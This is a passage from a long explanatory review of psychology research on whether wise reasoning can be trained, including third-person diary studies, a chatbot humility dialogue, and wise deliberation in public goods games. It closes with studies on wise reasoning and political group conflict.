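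An outsider's viewpoint may help Nina most, but that depends on which outsider she imagines. The observer in the marriage experiment is neutral, wants the best for both spouses and looks for the good that could come of the disagreement. Imagining this observer suits a quarrel about chores, but it could lead Nina to look for a benefit in being shouted at. A friend who cared about her safety would be more likely to ask why she needs permission to go out. As Solomon's paradox suggests, Nina might see the problem at once if it were happening to her friend.

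Nina can tell her situation from an ordinary bad patch by asking whether she can refuse Paul something without being afraid of him, and whether he ever gives way. These questions are a better guide than how heated their arguments get. A couple who shout about the washing-up may both feel free to say no, while Nina and Paul may hardly argue once she has stopped asking to go out.

The usual measures could rank the outcomes in Nina's case backwards. If she learned to see Paul's side and became less angry with him, her distress would fall and her marital quality might rise, even as she lost her friends and money. If she left him, her scores for love, trust and commitment would probably drop sharply. To find out whether wise reasoning helps someone like Nina, researchers would have to measure whether she was safe, had her own money, and could leave if she wanted to.

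## Whether wise reasoning can be taught

The couples in Chicago spent 21 minutes practising how to take an outsider's view of their arguments, but nobody checked whether they reasoned more wisely afterwards. One good answer written while following instructions is not enough to show that someone has learned to reason wisely.

A prompt changes how people reason while they follow it, and a randomized experiment that scores their reasoning immediately is enough to show that it works. A habit is something people do unprompted, so to test for one, researchers have to remove the instruction, wait, and give participants a new conflict to think about. A lasting change in a person would mean that they reason more wisely than they used to about many kinds of conflict, months or years later. Showing this would take repeated measurements long after the training ended, because how someone reasons on one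 occasion is a poor guide to how they usually reason.

Most experiments on self-distancing test prompts, as does a one-session exercise on conflict between groups. The plainest prompt is "Try to give a wise response", which Judith Glück and Paul Baltes tested in 2006. *Using the concept of wisdom to enhance the expression of wisdom knowledge*, Evidence-Based Wisdom's web summary of their experiment, explains that such instructions help people use wisdom-related knowledge they already have, more than they develop wisdom. The 2006 paper's subtitle mentions "differential effects of developmental preparedness", which suggests that the instruction helped some people more than others, depending on how prepared they already were.

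The effect of a prompt may also depend on the problem. *A Heart and A Mind* reports only limited evidence that talking to oneself in the third person directly improved reasoning about political issues in Australia. Participants in that study predicted how an issue would develop, whereas Grossmann and Kross asked people about a betrayal. *A Heart and A Mind* suggests that self-distancing may work better when the problem concerns the person directly.

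### A month of third-person diaries

In *Training for Wisdom*, Grossmann, Dorfman and colleagues (2021) tried to turn the third-person prompt into a habit. Their first experiment involved 149 Canadians, mostly students, with an average age of 22. Every day for four weeks, participants reported which of several social events they had experienced, such as an argument or a celebration. A computer program picked one event, giving priority to unpleasant ones, and asked them to describe it and their thoughts about it. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to write about themselves by name and with third-person pronouns, and 72 to use "I" and "me". Participants did no training on days without a suitable event, so they completed about nine entries on average.

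Participants took the test in the laboratory a week before the diary began and again a week after it ended. They recalled a recent conflict or irritating encounter, reflected on it for at least 30 seconds and wrote down their thoughts, with no instruction to use the third person. Two raters who didn't know which training each participant had done scored the texts for humility, change, others' perspectives, compromise and conflict resolution. On each theme, a text scored 1 for no mention, 2 for a single mention without depth, and up to 5 for several mentions with at least two in depth.

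Wise reasoning rose by an estimated 0.13 points in the third-person group and 0.02 in the first-person group. The difference between these changes was significant (p = .007), but the groups' scores after the training did not differ significantly (p = .32). The third-person group must therefore have started slightly lower and finished slightly higher. Part of its gain may be regression to the mean, since scores that are low by chance tend to rise when measured again.

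The second experiment dealt with this problem and added a group who received no instructions about pronouns. Grossmann and colleagues analyzed data from 406 American and Canadian adults, recruited online, who kept the diary for a week. A day after the week ended, the third-person group scored higher than both the first-person group and the group without instructions (p = .045 for each comparison). The advantage was small (r = .08), corresponding to less than 1% of the variation in scores.

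The table shows how much each component rose from before the diary to after it, expressed as r. A dash means no significant change. In the month-long experiment, no component rose significantly in the first-person group.

| Component | Month, third person | Week, third person | Week, first person | Week, no instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intellectual humility | .21 | .15 | .11 | – |
| Change | – | .15 | – | – |
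| Others' perspectives | .20 | .27 | .21 | .21 |
| Compromise | – | .12 | – | – |
| Conflict resolution | .18 | .23 | .15 | .16 |

In both experiments, people who wrote in the third person showed more humility and paid more attention to others' perspectives and to resolving conflict. But in the week-long experiment, attention to others' perspectives and to resolution rose in every group, so third-person writing can account for only part of those gains. Keeping any diary may help, or people may do better the second time they take the test. Grossmann and colleagues can't separate these explanations because every group kept a diary.

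### What the diary changed

According to the researchers, third-person writing works by widening a person's focus from "me" to "us". They tested this in the month-long experiment by counting how often people in the laboratory wrote words like "we" and "our" compared with "I" and "my". The share of "we" words rose after third-person training but not after first-person training. This shift statistically accounted for only about 14% of the gain in wise reasoning.

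Even the 14% is hard to interpret, because the pronouns and the wise reasoning were measured in the same texts. If Ralph writes "we could still sort this out", the sentence counts towards both a wider focus and a search for resolution. In a further analysis, the indirect effect appeared mainly in conflict resolution, where this overlap is most likely.

One day a week, participants could write in the diary however they liked. On those days, about 16% of the third-person group's references to themselves were in the third person, compared with 6% in the other group. In the laboratory, nobody referred to themselves that way. People evidently didn't get used to calling themselves by name, but they did reason a little more wisely about a new conflict a week after the last diary entry. This is modest evidence of a habit of thought, but not of a lasting change in the person, which would have to be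 tested with more than one conflict and over more than a week.

Participants in the month-long experiment also completed a follow-up survey a month later about conflicts they had had since the training. Grossmann and colleagues report, as a supplementary result, that third-person writing led to more positive feelings towards close others in these conflicts. People's forecasts of how they would feel about someone close during a disagreement also became more accurate. This is the longest-lasting benefit in the two experiments, and it fits Peetz and Grossmann's finding that people who reason wisely before a conflict feel warmer afterwards. But it concerns the diarists' feelings, and the close others did not report whether the diarists had treated them any better.

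People can also use third-person language to promote themselves. If Ralph tells his family that "Ralph has been more than patient", he is praising himself, not looking at himself from a distance. Grossmann and colleagues tested such public, strategic uses in an additional experiment and concluded that they are less likely to make people reason wisely. They also say that an independent team needs to repeat the main result before we can be confident in it.

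### Hardship and mindfulness

Many people believe that life teaches wisdom, especially through suffering. Clinical psychologists call the general idea post-traumatic growth. Anna Dorfman, who also worked on the diary experiments, told Kara-Yakoubian (*Longitudinal study examines the effects of adversity on wise reasoning*, 2022) that the idea had sounded to her team "a bit like wishful thinking". They tested it in *None the wiser*, the year-long study of 499 adults, who also rated how far they had stepped back from each bad event.

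Wise reasoning did not increase over a year, whether people had faced social conflicts, money trouble or illness. It stayed stable among people who tended to distance themselves from these events, which implies some decline among those who distanced themselves less. Dorfman regards this stability as a form of resilience and thinks it may matter as much as growth.

The researchers didn't assign people to self-distance, so the stability may have another cause. Someone with a secure job and supportive friends may find it easier both to step back from a bad event and to keep reasoning well. They also didn't measure wisdom before the study began, and a year may be too short for growth to appear. The results still count against the belief that a bad year usually makes people wiser.

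Smith and colleagues, apparently using the same data, found that when people reported more self-distancing and more distress than was usual for them, they also reported more wise reasoning three months later. They did not find this pattern for social support. The two results are compatible, because average wise reasoning can stay the same while some people reason more wisely after a painful event and others less wisely. Together, the results suggest that how people respond to a hardship matters more than whether they have had one, though only an experiment could confirm that.

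Mindfulness, usually defined as deliberate, non-judgmental awareness of the present moment, is another candidate. *Longitudinal Association Between Mindfulness and Wisdom* (Wang and Cheng, 2025) surveyed 719 first-year students at two Chinese universities in October, November and January. The students rated their own mindfulness and filled in the SWIS and a Chinese questionnaire on "wise thinking", which also measures benevolence and insight.

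SWIS scores started at 3.67 out of 5 and rose slightly, with an estimated linear increase of 0.06 points (p = .006). More mindful students had higher scores. In a model that separates stable differences between students from changes within each student, those who were more mindful than usual at one survey reasoned more wisely at the next, but wiser reasoning did not predict later mindfulness. This pattern is consistent with mindfulness promoting wise reasoning.

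However, the students' average mindfulness did not change over the period, so it can't explain why their average wisdom rose. Their scores could have risen because they were in their first months at university or because they were answering the same questions for the third time. A second analysis, which compared students' mindfulness with their own starting level, gave weaker results. The link with wise reasoning narrowly missed significance (p = .056), although Wang and Cheng call it significant, and there was no sign of a link with wise thinking (p = .84). Since nobody taught the students mindfulness, the study can't show that a mindfulness course would make anyone wiser.

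### Twelve minutes with a chatbot

In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, Mahjabin and Baten (2026) directly taught general intellectual humility, which is humility as an overall tendency rather than about a particular issue. This is only one component of wise reasoning, and they did not ask about any actual quarrel. Earlier attempts to raise it had been discouraging. Mahjabin and Baten cite a five-week philosophy course and a week-long philosophy summer camp, neither of which clearly made students humbler.

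They recruited 400 American adults online and randomly assigned half of them to a structured text conversation with GPT-4.1, a large language model. It lasted at least 12 minutes and had three stages:

1. Participants recalled what intellectual humility involves and explained it in their own words.
2. They applied it to situations and analysed their own responses.
3. They made up or remembered cases in which humility helps, or its absence causes trouble, and justified them.

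After each answer, the model replied briefly and asked one open question that built on what the person had written. The other 200 participants chatted with the same model for about as long about American health care, firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs.

Participants rated six statements about their own humility from 1 to 7 before the conversation, right after it and two weeks later. The average rose by 0.26 points after the humility dialogue and by 0.07 after the other chats, a difference of 0.19 (95% CI 0.11 to 0.27). The estimated difference was still 0.19 two weeks later, based on the 346 people who completed all three surveys and others with partial data. The difference did not vary detectably with political party or personality.

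Mahjabin and Baten report an effect of g = 0.46, calculated by dividing the difference by the spread of people's changes in score. The usual method, dividing by the spread of the scores themselves, gives about 0.25. The dialogue added the equivalent of roughly one point on one of the six statements. By a standard test for change beyond measurement error, 14.5% of those who had the humility dialogue improved, compared with 4.5% of the others.

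The comparison group rules out some explanations, such as the novelty of talking to an AI or the effect of answering the same questions again, but not the possibility that participants learned which answers sound humble. The model was instructed to teach awareness of the limits of one's knowledge, openness to opposing views, and willingness to revise beliefs when the evidence is strong. Participants spent 12 minutes explaining why this kind of thinking is good, then answered a questionnaire about whether they accept that their beliefs may be wrong, value opinions that differ from their own, and reconsider their opinions when they meet new evidence.

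The effect lasted two weeks, but people can remember a lesson for that long without living by it. Mahjabin and Baten reply that the wish to look good doesn't unduly affect answers to the questionnaire, and that people who score higher on such scales tend to behave more humbly, for example by seeking information. They also argue that behaviour is an ambiguous measure, because someone may be polite in a disagreement out of humility or only to avoid a row. These are fair points about ordinary respondents, but coaching can weaken the link between a score and what it normally indicates, much as a pupil who has memorised last year's exam may get a high mark without knowing the subject.

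Some longer programmes have the same difficulty. Chow and Fung (2021), in *Narrative Group Intervention to Rediscover Life Wisdom*, randomly assigned 75 of 157 older adults in Hong Kong to four two-hour group sessions about their life stories, and put the rest on a waiting list. Those who attended rated themselves as wiser, and the gain persisted over an eight-month follow-up, much longer than in the diary or chatbot experiments. But they were still rating their own wisdom, after sessions designed to help them discover how wise they were.

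*Wisdom psychotherapy in adjustment disorders* (Linden, 2025) used a more demanding comparison. Patients who were struggling after a difficult life event received either group wisdom therapy or another active treatment. Scores on a scale of wisdom competencies rose by 5.3 points with wisdom therapy and by 0.4 with the other treatment. Linden calls the difference significant, but the abstract gives a p-value of 0.13, which is not significant by the usual standard. Unless that is a misprint, the result is only suggestive.

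### From wiser answers to wiser conduct

Coaching is less likely to explain the results of the diary experiments. Nobody told the diarists that the aim was humility or compromise, and raters scored what they wrote about a new conflict rather than relying on self-ratings. Diarists who wanted to please the researchers would have had to guess which themes would raise their score. The small gain from the diary is therefore better evidence that reasoning changed than the somewhat larger gain from the chatbot.

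It is still a change in what people write when they are alone and have time to think. Ralph could write a page about Dawn's point of view on Sunday and still shout at her on Monday. Mahjabin and Baten similarly leave open whether the gain seen with a friendly, accepting chatbot, which poses little threat to anyone's pride, would carry over to a disagreement with a person when more is at stake.

Glück and Weststrate found surprisingly little research on how wise people deal with difficult situations in real life, and much of it relies on people's descriptions of behaviour they consider wise. From those descriptions, they assembled a sequence of observable steps. In this sequence, a wise person first finds out the facts and listens calmly to everyone involved, then weighs possible solutions and checks their own biases, and finally tries the best available option and adjusts it if it fails.

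Someone could check whether training had made Ralph do these things. Dawn could report whether he asked why she had ordered the stone and whether he let her finish, without knowing if he had kept a diary. A recording of the call would be better evidence. Reaching an agreement would be a poorer test, because Glück and Weststrate argue that behaviour can be wise even if it ends badly. Dawn might hang up on Ralph even if he listened, offered a fair share of the cost and apologised for the six years' delay.

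## Wise deliberation and cooperation in public goods games

A headstone is an example of what economists call a public good, something people can enjoy whether or not they helped pay for it. Curt could visit his parents' grave and admire the stone even if Dawn had paid for all of it, which gives him a reason to let her. Players in a public goods game face the same temptation with real money. They choose how much to put in a common pot, which the researchers multiply and divide equally among the players. The game measures what people do rather than what they write, so psychologists have used it to test whether wise reasoning makes people more cooperative.

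### Why keeping the money pays

Grossmann, Brienza and Bobocel (2017), in *Wise Deliberation Sustains Cooperation*, used a four-player public goods game with anonymous participants recruited online. Each player received $0.40 and decided how much to contribute to a shared pot, in steps of two cents. The researchers doubled the pot and split it evenly among all four players, including any who gave nothing.

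If all four players give everything, the pot of $1.60 becomes $3.20 and each player ends up with $0.80. If nobody gives, each keeps $0.40. If three players give everything and one free-rides, the pot of $1.20 becomes $2.40 and each player receives $0.60. The free-rider also keeps the original $0.40 and ends up with $1.00.

| Number of other players who give everything | Payoff from keeping $0.40 | Payoff from giving $0.40 |
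|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.40 | $0.20 |
| 1 | $0.60 | $0.40 |
| 2 | $0.80 | $0.60 |
| 3 | $1.00 | $0.80 |

In every row, giving everything costs the player 20 cents. Suppose a player contributes *c* cents and the other three contribute *S* cents between them. Then:

payoff = 40 − *c* + 2(*c* + *S*)/4 = 40 − *c*/2 + *S*/2

Players control only *c*, and each cent they contribute lowers their own payoff by half a cent, whatever the others do. But it brings half a cent to each of the other three, so the group gains a cent overall. Players who care only about their own money should give nothing, although all four would end up with twice as much money if they all gave everything than if they all gave nothing.

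In daily life, selfish people often cooperate because they want a good reputation or expect something in return. These players had no such reason, since they were anonymous and played only once.

### Whether thinking makes people selfish

People give a good deal in such games anyway, and psychologists disagree about why. *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (Rand, Greene and Nowak, 2012) reported ten studies in which people who decided faster cooperated more. In some of the experiments, one group had to decide within 10 seconds and another had to wait at least 10 seconds, and the hurried group gave more.

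Their explanation became known as the social heuristics hypothesis. Cooperation usually benefits people in everyday life, where they meet again and can punish cheats, so it becomes a habit. Hurried players follow the habit, while those with more time notice that this game is different and keep their money. If this is right, Ralph is more likely to cooperate if Dawn presses him for an answer on the phone than if she lets him sleep on it.

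The result has not held up well. Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, combined 21 new runs of one of the experiments. These involved 3,596 people in 12 countries, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Project Examines Cooperation Under Time Pressure*. Players under time pressure contributed 0.37 percentage points less of their money than those who had to wait, practically no difference. In the original data, they contributed 8.6 points more.

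The dispute is about whether to exclude players who missed the deadline. In the replication, about two-thirds of the hurried players took too long, while 7.5% of the players who were supposed to wait didn't. When the researchers excluded everyone who broke the time limit, as in the original study, the hurried players gave 10.37 points more than the others.

Excluding people who miss the deadline can produce such a gap even if time pressure changes nobody's behaviour. Suppose half of all people decide quickly and give 80% of their money, while the other half decide slowly and give 50%. Under time pressure, the slow half miss the deadline and drop out of the analysis, so the remaining players average 80%. In the group told to wait, almost everyone does so and the average is 65%, which leaves a 15-point gap due entirely to the exclusions. Rand replied that further analyses also pointed to a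 real effect of time pressure, and that the replication could not rule out such an effect.

Later work makes a large effect of intuition on cooperation unlikely. *The intuitive cooperation hypothesis revisited* (Kvarven, Strømland and colleagues, 2020) pooled 82 experiments with 29,315 participants. These experiments encouraged intuition by putting people under time pressure, tiring or distracting them, or telling them to follow their feelings. Encouraging intuition raised contributions by 2.19 percentage points, but this depended on six experiments that told players to rely on emotion rather than reason. Players may have taken that instruction as a hint to be nice. Without those six, the effect was 1 point and not significant (p = .076). A single study would need about 50,000 participants to have a good chance of detecting an effect that small. For simple generosity, *Altruism, fast and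 slow?* (Fromell, Nosenzo and Owens) similarly found an average effect very close to zero across 22 experiments.

Rand has argued that experiments would find a larger effect if more people obeyed the time limits. Kvarven and colleagues found no clear sign of this. *Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions* (Isler, Gächter and colleagues, 2021) reports two preregistered experiments with 3,653 people in Britain, which also found no clear sign of it. In the first, 93.6% of hurried players met the 10-second deadline, but the time limits made no difference to giving.

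For the second, they cut the deadline to 5 seconds because 10 seconds had apparently left people enough time to think. This time the hurried players gave slightly less than those who had to wait, 6.20 of their 10 tokens against 6.50 (p = .043). The whole difference came from a version of the game where the tokens start in the pot and players decide how many to take out. In the usual version, the averages were the same, but 4.8% of players gave nothing after a delay, compared with 0.8% under pressure, which gives some support to Rand's view. *Rethinking spontaneous giving* also reports that extreme time pressure made people less cooperative in a related two-player game.

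Isler, Maule and Starmer (2018), however, found in *Is intuition really cooperative?* that time pressure increased cooperation. They described this as the first such evidence from researchers unconnected with Rand's group, but all three also worked on the larger 2021 experiments, which did not show the effect.

Deliberation therefore seems to have little effect on cooperation on average. This is a problem for the idea that wise reasoning stops deliberation from reducing cooperation, because deliberation may not reduce it in the first place. But the average effect could also be small because deliberation makes some people more generous and others less. Grossmann and his co-authors reported something like this in their first experiment.

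### Wise reasoners who had to wait

The first experiment included 634 American adults. They recalled a difficult situation with a close friend and rated their reasoning on the SWIS, with one extra item kept by accident. They also played the game once, either before or after the questionnaire, with some anagrams in between to clear their minds. A computer randomly assigned 169 to decide in under 10 seconds, 200 to think for at least 10 seconds, and 265 to receive no instruction about time.

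Among players who had to wait, those who had reasoned more wisely about their friend gave more to the strangers in their group (p = .002). Each extra point on the five-point wisdom scale was associated with giving about 11 percentage points more. Wise reasoning made no difference among the other players. Grossmann and colleagues combined the hurried players and those without instructions into one group, because they took about equally long to decide. In this analysis, the effect of waiting depended on how wisely people reasoned (p = .019). With the three groups kept separate, the overall test narrowly missed significance (p = .055), but a direct comparison of the waiting and uninstructed groups was significant (p = .018).

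The effects within each group are less certain. Waiting lowered contributions by 8.56 points among people one standard deviation below the average for wise reasoning (p = .051), and raised them by 6.02 points among those one standard deviation above it (p = .177). Neither change was clearly different from zero, so the experiment is evidence that waiting affected the two groups differently, but it doesn't establish that waiting made less wise people give less or wiser people give more. For someone with average wise reasoning, the figures imply that waiting lowered giving by only about 1.3 points, which fits the large replications.

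The article and its supplement don't give the unit of these figures. They can't be cents, because players used a slider to choose between 0 and 40 cents, and amounts in that range have a standard deviation of at most 20. In groups of this size, the standard errors would then be at most about 2.4, but the published ones are about 4.4. Percentages of the $0.40 fit much better. If the figures are percentages, unwise players gave about 3.4 cents less after waiting, and wise players gave 2.4 cents more.

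Grossmann and colleagues had also left out people who broke the time limits, but their result remained when they put back those who were too slow in the hurried group (p = .015) or too quick in the waiting group (p = .042). It also remained when they controlled for education and trust in others. They found no sign of it among people who misunderstood which choices paid best. This makes sense, because someone who doesn't realise that keeping the money pays has no temptation to think about.

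### Third-person players and a bird's-eye view

People who reason wisely differ from others in many ways, so the next two experiments tried to change how players looked at the game. In the second study, 547 people reread the rules for at least 25 seconds before deciding. The researchers randomly assigned 272 of them to think in the first person ("What would I do?") and 275 to use their own name ("What would Chris do?"), a form of self-distancing. Players had no time limit, but the researchers recorded how long each one took.

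In the third experiment, 464 people saw a banner at the top of every survey page. For some it read "here and now", and for others "bird's-eye view". The researchers also told 204 randomly chosen participants to wait at least 10 seconds before deciding.

In both experiments, players who took longer to decide gave less if they had the first-person instruction or the "here and now" banner. Decision time was not significantly linked to giving among players who had the third-person instruction or the "bird's-eye view" banner. The table shows the published slopes converted to percentage points, with the units interpreted as before.

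| Experiment | Viewpoint | Change in giving for each extra second | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | First person | −0.80 points | < .001 |
| 2 | Third person | −0.11 points | .13 |
| 3 | "Here and now" | −1.0 points | < .001 |
| 3 | "Bird's-eye view" | −0.2 points | .29 |

The slopes differed significantly between viewpoints in both experiments (p = .004 and .011). Across the three experiments, Grossmann and colleagues estimated small to medium effects related to wisdom (d = 0.17 to 0.44).

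A few very slow players may have contributed to the result of the second experiment. Half the players decided within about 11 seconds, but one took 451. Even a line that started at 100% of the money would reach zero in about two minutes if it fell by 0.8 points a second, so a player who takes more than seven minutes makes the fitted line flatter, whatever that player gives. The slope's standard error was 0.08 in the third-person group and 0.22 in the first-person group, which suggests that decision times varied much more in the third-person group and that the slowest player was probably in it. The data are public, so anyone could repeat the analysis without that player.

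A bigger problem is that players chose how long to take instead of being randomly assigned a decision time, and statistical controls can't fully correct for that. Someone who spends 40 seconds on the decision may be thinking hard, but may also be confused, distracted or torn between two options. According to one rival theory, people decide quickly when they have a strong preference, and take longer and choose something in the middle when they are torn. Slower players did make less extreme contributions in all three experiments. When Grossmann and colleagues allowed for this, the difference between the viewpoints remained in the second and third experiments, so being torn isn't the whole explanation.

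Only the third experiment assigned both the viewpoint and the delay at random, so it is the fairest test of whether an outsider's viewpoint changes the effect of deliberation. The delay had no significant effect on contributions, and its effect did not differ significantly between the two banners. But the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. It had an average of 116 players in each of its four groups. If contributions varied as much as in the first experiment, the effect of the delay would have had to differ between the banners by about 13 points to reach significance.

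Grossmann and colleagues did find an indirect effect. The instruction to wait made people take longer to decide, and people who took longer under the "here and now" banner gave less. From these two links, the researchers estimated that waiting lowered giving through longer decision times under that banner, but not clearly under the other one. The first link comes from random assignment, but the second is the same correlation as before between giving and the decision times people chose themselves. The estimate therefore doesn't show that making people think longer changes what they give.

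### Fairness, "we" and second thoughts

According to Grossmann and colleagues, people who think about a public goods game from their own perspective see a contest in which they might lose money. People who take an outsider's perspective are more likely to think about shared goals and the kind of person they want to be. Thinking longer strengthens whichever view they started with.

The second experiment tested this by asking players what they thought its central research question was. Players who had used their own names were more likely to mention generosity, common goals or morality (p = .012), while first-person players were more likely to mention risk, selfishness or differences between individuals (p = .008). In the third experiment, players listed the three to five most important factors in their decision, and a computer program counted moral words and words such as "we". Longer deliberation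 was associated with more moral words under the "bird's-eye view" banner than under the other one. People who used more of either kind of word also gave more. After the researchers accounted for these words, the difference between the two slopes was no longer significant (p = .138).

But players gave their reasons after deciding. A player who has just contributed 40 cents may write "it was fair to everyone" to make sense of the choice, not because thoughts of fairness led to it. The program also counted words about cooperation as moral words, and generous players would naturally use them to describe what they had done.

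Another proposed explanation is that an observer realises that similar dilemmas will come up again, which makes cooperation more attractive. That would be a poor reason to contribute for someone trying to earn more in this game, since the instructions said that people couldn't take part twice, but it could be a good reason for someone who wants to follow the same principle in every such situation. Wise reasoning might therefore change what people want from the game or how accurately they see it, and only a change in what they want would make contributing reasonable here.

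Taking an outsider's viewpoint might also change how much players expect others to give. In the experiments by Isler and colleagues, people's contributions correlated at .65 with these expectations. If an outsider's viewpoint led people to expect more from strangers, they would probably give more even if they cared no more about fairness. Grossmann and colleagues controlled for general trust in the first experiment, but a player's trust in people met in daily life differs from what the player expects this particular group to give.

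### What "sustained" means in a single round

*Wise Deliberation Sustains Cooperation* uses "sustains" to mean that, among people with the outsider's viewpoint, those who took 30 seconds to decide gave about as much as those who took 5. Each player made only one decision, so the study compared different people and did not observe whether anyone changed their mind or kept cooperating over time. The similar amounts also don't show that these people gave a lot, because the amounts would match just as well if everyone had given 10 cents.

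Repeated rounds would instead test whether people keep giving after they have seen others keep their money. Many players are conditional cooperators, who give more when others do. Isler and colleagues put 63% of players in this category in the usual version of their game. Suppose three such players give all 40 cents in the first round, and then each matches the average of what the other three players gave in the previous round. The fourth player never gives anything. In the second round, each cooperator matches the average of 40, 40 and 0, which is about 27 cents. In the third, they each give about 18 cents, and in the fourth about 12. One free-rider has reduced the others' giving by about 70%, although none of them became more selfish.

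In the second round, a wise player might give generously once more, because the free-rider may have misunderstood the rules. By the fourth round that is hard to believe, and continuing to pay would resemble the series of concessions Nina made to Paul. Brienza and colleagues linked wise reasoning to a balance between cooperating and protecting oneself, so someone who reasons wisely might give less as the game goes on, which researchers would score as a failure if they looked only at the cents contributed.

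The stakes were also tiny. Giving everything cost a player 20 cents, so people could feel generous for very little money. Grossmann and colleagues suggest testing larger incentives, repeated games and partners who aren't anonymous. Their players came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and many of them knew this kind of game. Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester (2014), in *Does Intuition Cause Cooperation?*, cite a 2013 survey in which the typical American worker on the site reported having taken part in 10 public goods games. Experienced players may respond less to a banner or a time limit because they have already decided how to play.

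### A €100 decision in nine countries

A much larger study avoids some of these problems, although it used donations rather than a public goods game. In *Wisdom and Prosocial Behavior*, Andor, Grossmann and colleagues (2024) surveyed 13,500 households in nine European countries. Participants decided how to divide €100 between themselves and atmosfair, a climate charity that would use the donations to fund small electricity grids for villages without power. The researchers carried out the decisions of a randomly chosen 1% of participants, who received a shopping voucher for the amount they had kept.

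Some participants rated their reasoning in a past conflict on a 10-item version of the SWIS, others rated how wisely they had thought about the donation itself, and some did both. People who scored higher on either measure donated more, but the associations were weak. Donations were about 0.08 standard deviations larger for each standard deviation increase in wise reasoning about a past conflict, and about 0.13 larger for wise reasoning about the donation. After accounting for age, sex, education and income, the two measures explained 0.6% and 1.6% of the remaining variation in donations, respectively. Wise reasoning about a past conflict was also associated with giving blood, volunteering, voting and following the rules during the COVID-19 pandemic. The donation result is more trustworthy because donating could cost participants real money, whereas people who like to describe themselves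 as considerate might report both wise thoughts and good deeds.

Andor and colleagues also randomly asked some participants to take an observer's viewpoint just before they decided. This raised their wise-reasoning scores slightly compared with unprompted participants (p = .013), but it didn't make them donate more. The researchers conclude that generosity goes with a lasting tendency to reason wisely, and they doubt that brief prompts can increase generosity. Their doubt is a fair warning against expecting much from a short message such as a "bird's-eye view" banner. Their claim about a lasting tendency goes further than the data because, as in the diary research, a single conflict or donation is a poor guide to how someone usually reasons. The prompts also changed people's reasoning so little that a real effect of wiser reasoning on donations would have been hard to detect.

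Another group in the experiment imagined being a beneficiary of the project. They donated slightly more than those who imagined being an observer, but their wise-reasoning scores were about the same. Andor and colleagues suspect that imagining being a beneficiary raises donations by making the beneficiary's interest feel like one's own, rather than through wisdom. Ralph might likewise pay more towards the headstone after imagining that he was Dawn than after imagining that he was a neighbour, without reasoning any more wisely about what he owed.

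## Wise reasoning in political and group conflict

Ralph has known Dawn all his life, so he knows a lot that could help him imagine her side of the quarrel. But in political, religious and ethnic conflicts, people judge millions of strangers by the group they belong to, and much of what they know about that group comes from the news. Psychologists have found that people who reason wisely about such conflicts usually feel warmer towards the other group, but brief exercises in wise reasoning have had only small effects on those feelings and no clear effect on behaviour.

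### Disliking opponents and disagreeing with them

People use "polarization" for both the distance between opinions and the hostility between camps. Political scientists call the hostility affective polarization, and *The evolving study of political polarization*, a review of the field, separates it from disagreement about issues. Suppose Ralph wants his country to admit more immigrants and Curt wants it to admit fewer. They may still go fishing together every summer, while two members of rival parties might want nearly the same immigration policy and be unable to stand each other.

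Researchers often measure hostility with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate a group from 0 (extremely cold) to 100 (extremely warm). In research on wise reasoning, attitude polarization is usually the rating of the ingroup minus the rating of the outgroup. If Ralph gives his own party 80 and the other party 30, his score is 50. The score would fall to 40 if he rated either the other party 10 points higher or his own party 10 points lower. It doesn't measure his views on policy issues such as immigration.

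Dislike can fall while disagreement stays the same. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,983 people, some of whom were presented with a member of the other party who agreed with them. Compared with the reference group, their gap in warmth toward the two parties shrank by 6.1 points, and they saw the parties as 11.4 points closer on the issues. But the measure of actual disagreement, which the paper confusingly labels "attitude polarization", barely changed (0.7 points, 95% CI −0.9 to 2.3).

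Nearly all the studies of wise reasoning and group conflict measure dislike. One early experiment also asked about political views.

### Watching an American election from Iceland

That experiment appeared in *Boosting wisdom* (Kross and Grossmann, 2012). Three weeks before the 2008 presidential election, the researchers recruited 54 students with strong political views, 47 very liberal and 7 very conservative. Each student read summaries of both parties' positions and chose two issues that mattered to them. They then told an interviewer how these issues would develop over the next four years if the candidate they opposed won.

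The researchers randomly assigned 29 students to imagine this future as a US citizen living in the United States and 25 to imagine it as a citizen of Iceland living in Iceland. Two coders who didn't know the students' assignments rated the transcripts from 1 to 3 for intellectual humility and for recognition that things change. The Iceland group scored higher on both (p = .001 and .002), and the instruction accounted for nearly a fifth of the variation in each. The coders didn't score compromise or attention to others' perspectives, so the experiment tested only part of wise reasoning.

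The students placed themselves on a 10-point scale from liberal to conservative before and after the experiment. Those who had imagined living in Iceland moved towards the middle relative to the others (p = .03). Finally, the researchers invited everyone to join a bipartisan group that would discuss politics informally. Eight of the 25 distanced students left an email address (32%), compared with 3 of the 29 immersed students (10%).

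The offer is the most interesting part of the experiment because leaving an address takes slightly more commitment than ticking a box. But the difference in sign-ups narrowly missed significance (p = .059), and Fisher's exact test, which suits such small counts, gives about .09. *Cultivating wisdom*, a University of Michigan press release, nevertheless states without qualification that distanced students were more likely to sign up. The researchers measured only who left an address, so we don't know whether any of these students would have attended, or listened if they had.

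Students who pretended to be Icelanders may have given humbler answers without thinking any better, because an Icelander, like someone advising a friend, knows less about the problem and has less to lose. The role may also have changed how students described their own ideology. After several minutes as a Scandinavian-style voter, a student might call herself less liberal without having changed her mind about any policy. The shift towards the middle was almost uncorrelated with how wisely the students had reasoned (r = −.09), which gives little support to the idea that wiser reasoning caused it.

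The closest later test, the Australian study *A Heart and A Mind*, used third-person language instead of asking participants to imagine living abroad, and its results were weaker.

### Five conflicts in Hong Kong, the United States and Canada

In *Wise reasoning, intergroup positivity, and attitude polarization across contexts*, Brienza, Kung and Chao (2021) studied people on one or both sides of conflicts then in the news. In each of the first five studies, participants read about the conflict, filled in the SWIS about how they had just thought about it, and rated the groups involved. The table's last column shows how much warmer people felt towards the outgroup, on the 100-point thermometer, for each extra point on the five-point SWIS.

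| Study | Conflict | Participants | Extra warmth towards the outgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Umbrella Movement protests, Hong Kong, 2014 | 42 protesters, 33 non-protesters | Not measured on the thermometer |
| 2 | Protests after a Black man died in police custody, Baltimore, 2015 | 337 Americans | Not measured on the thermometer |
| 3 | Visitors from mainland China, Hong Kong, 2015 | 298 Hong Kong Chinese | 7.9 |
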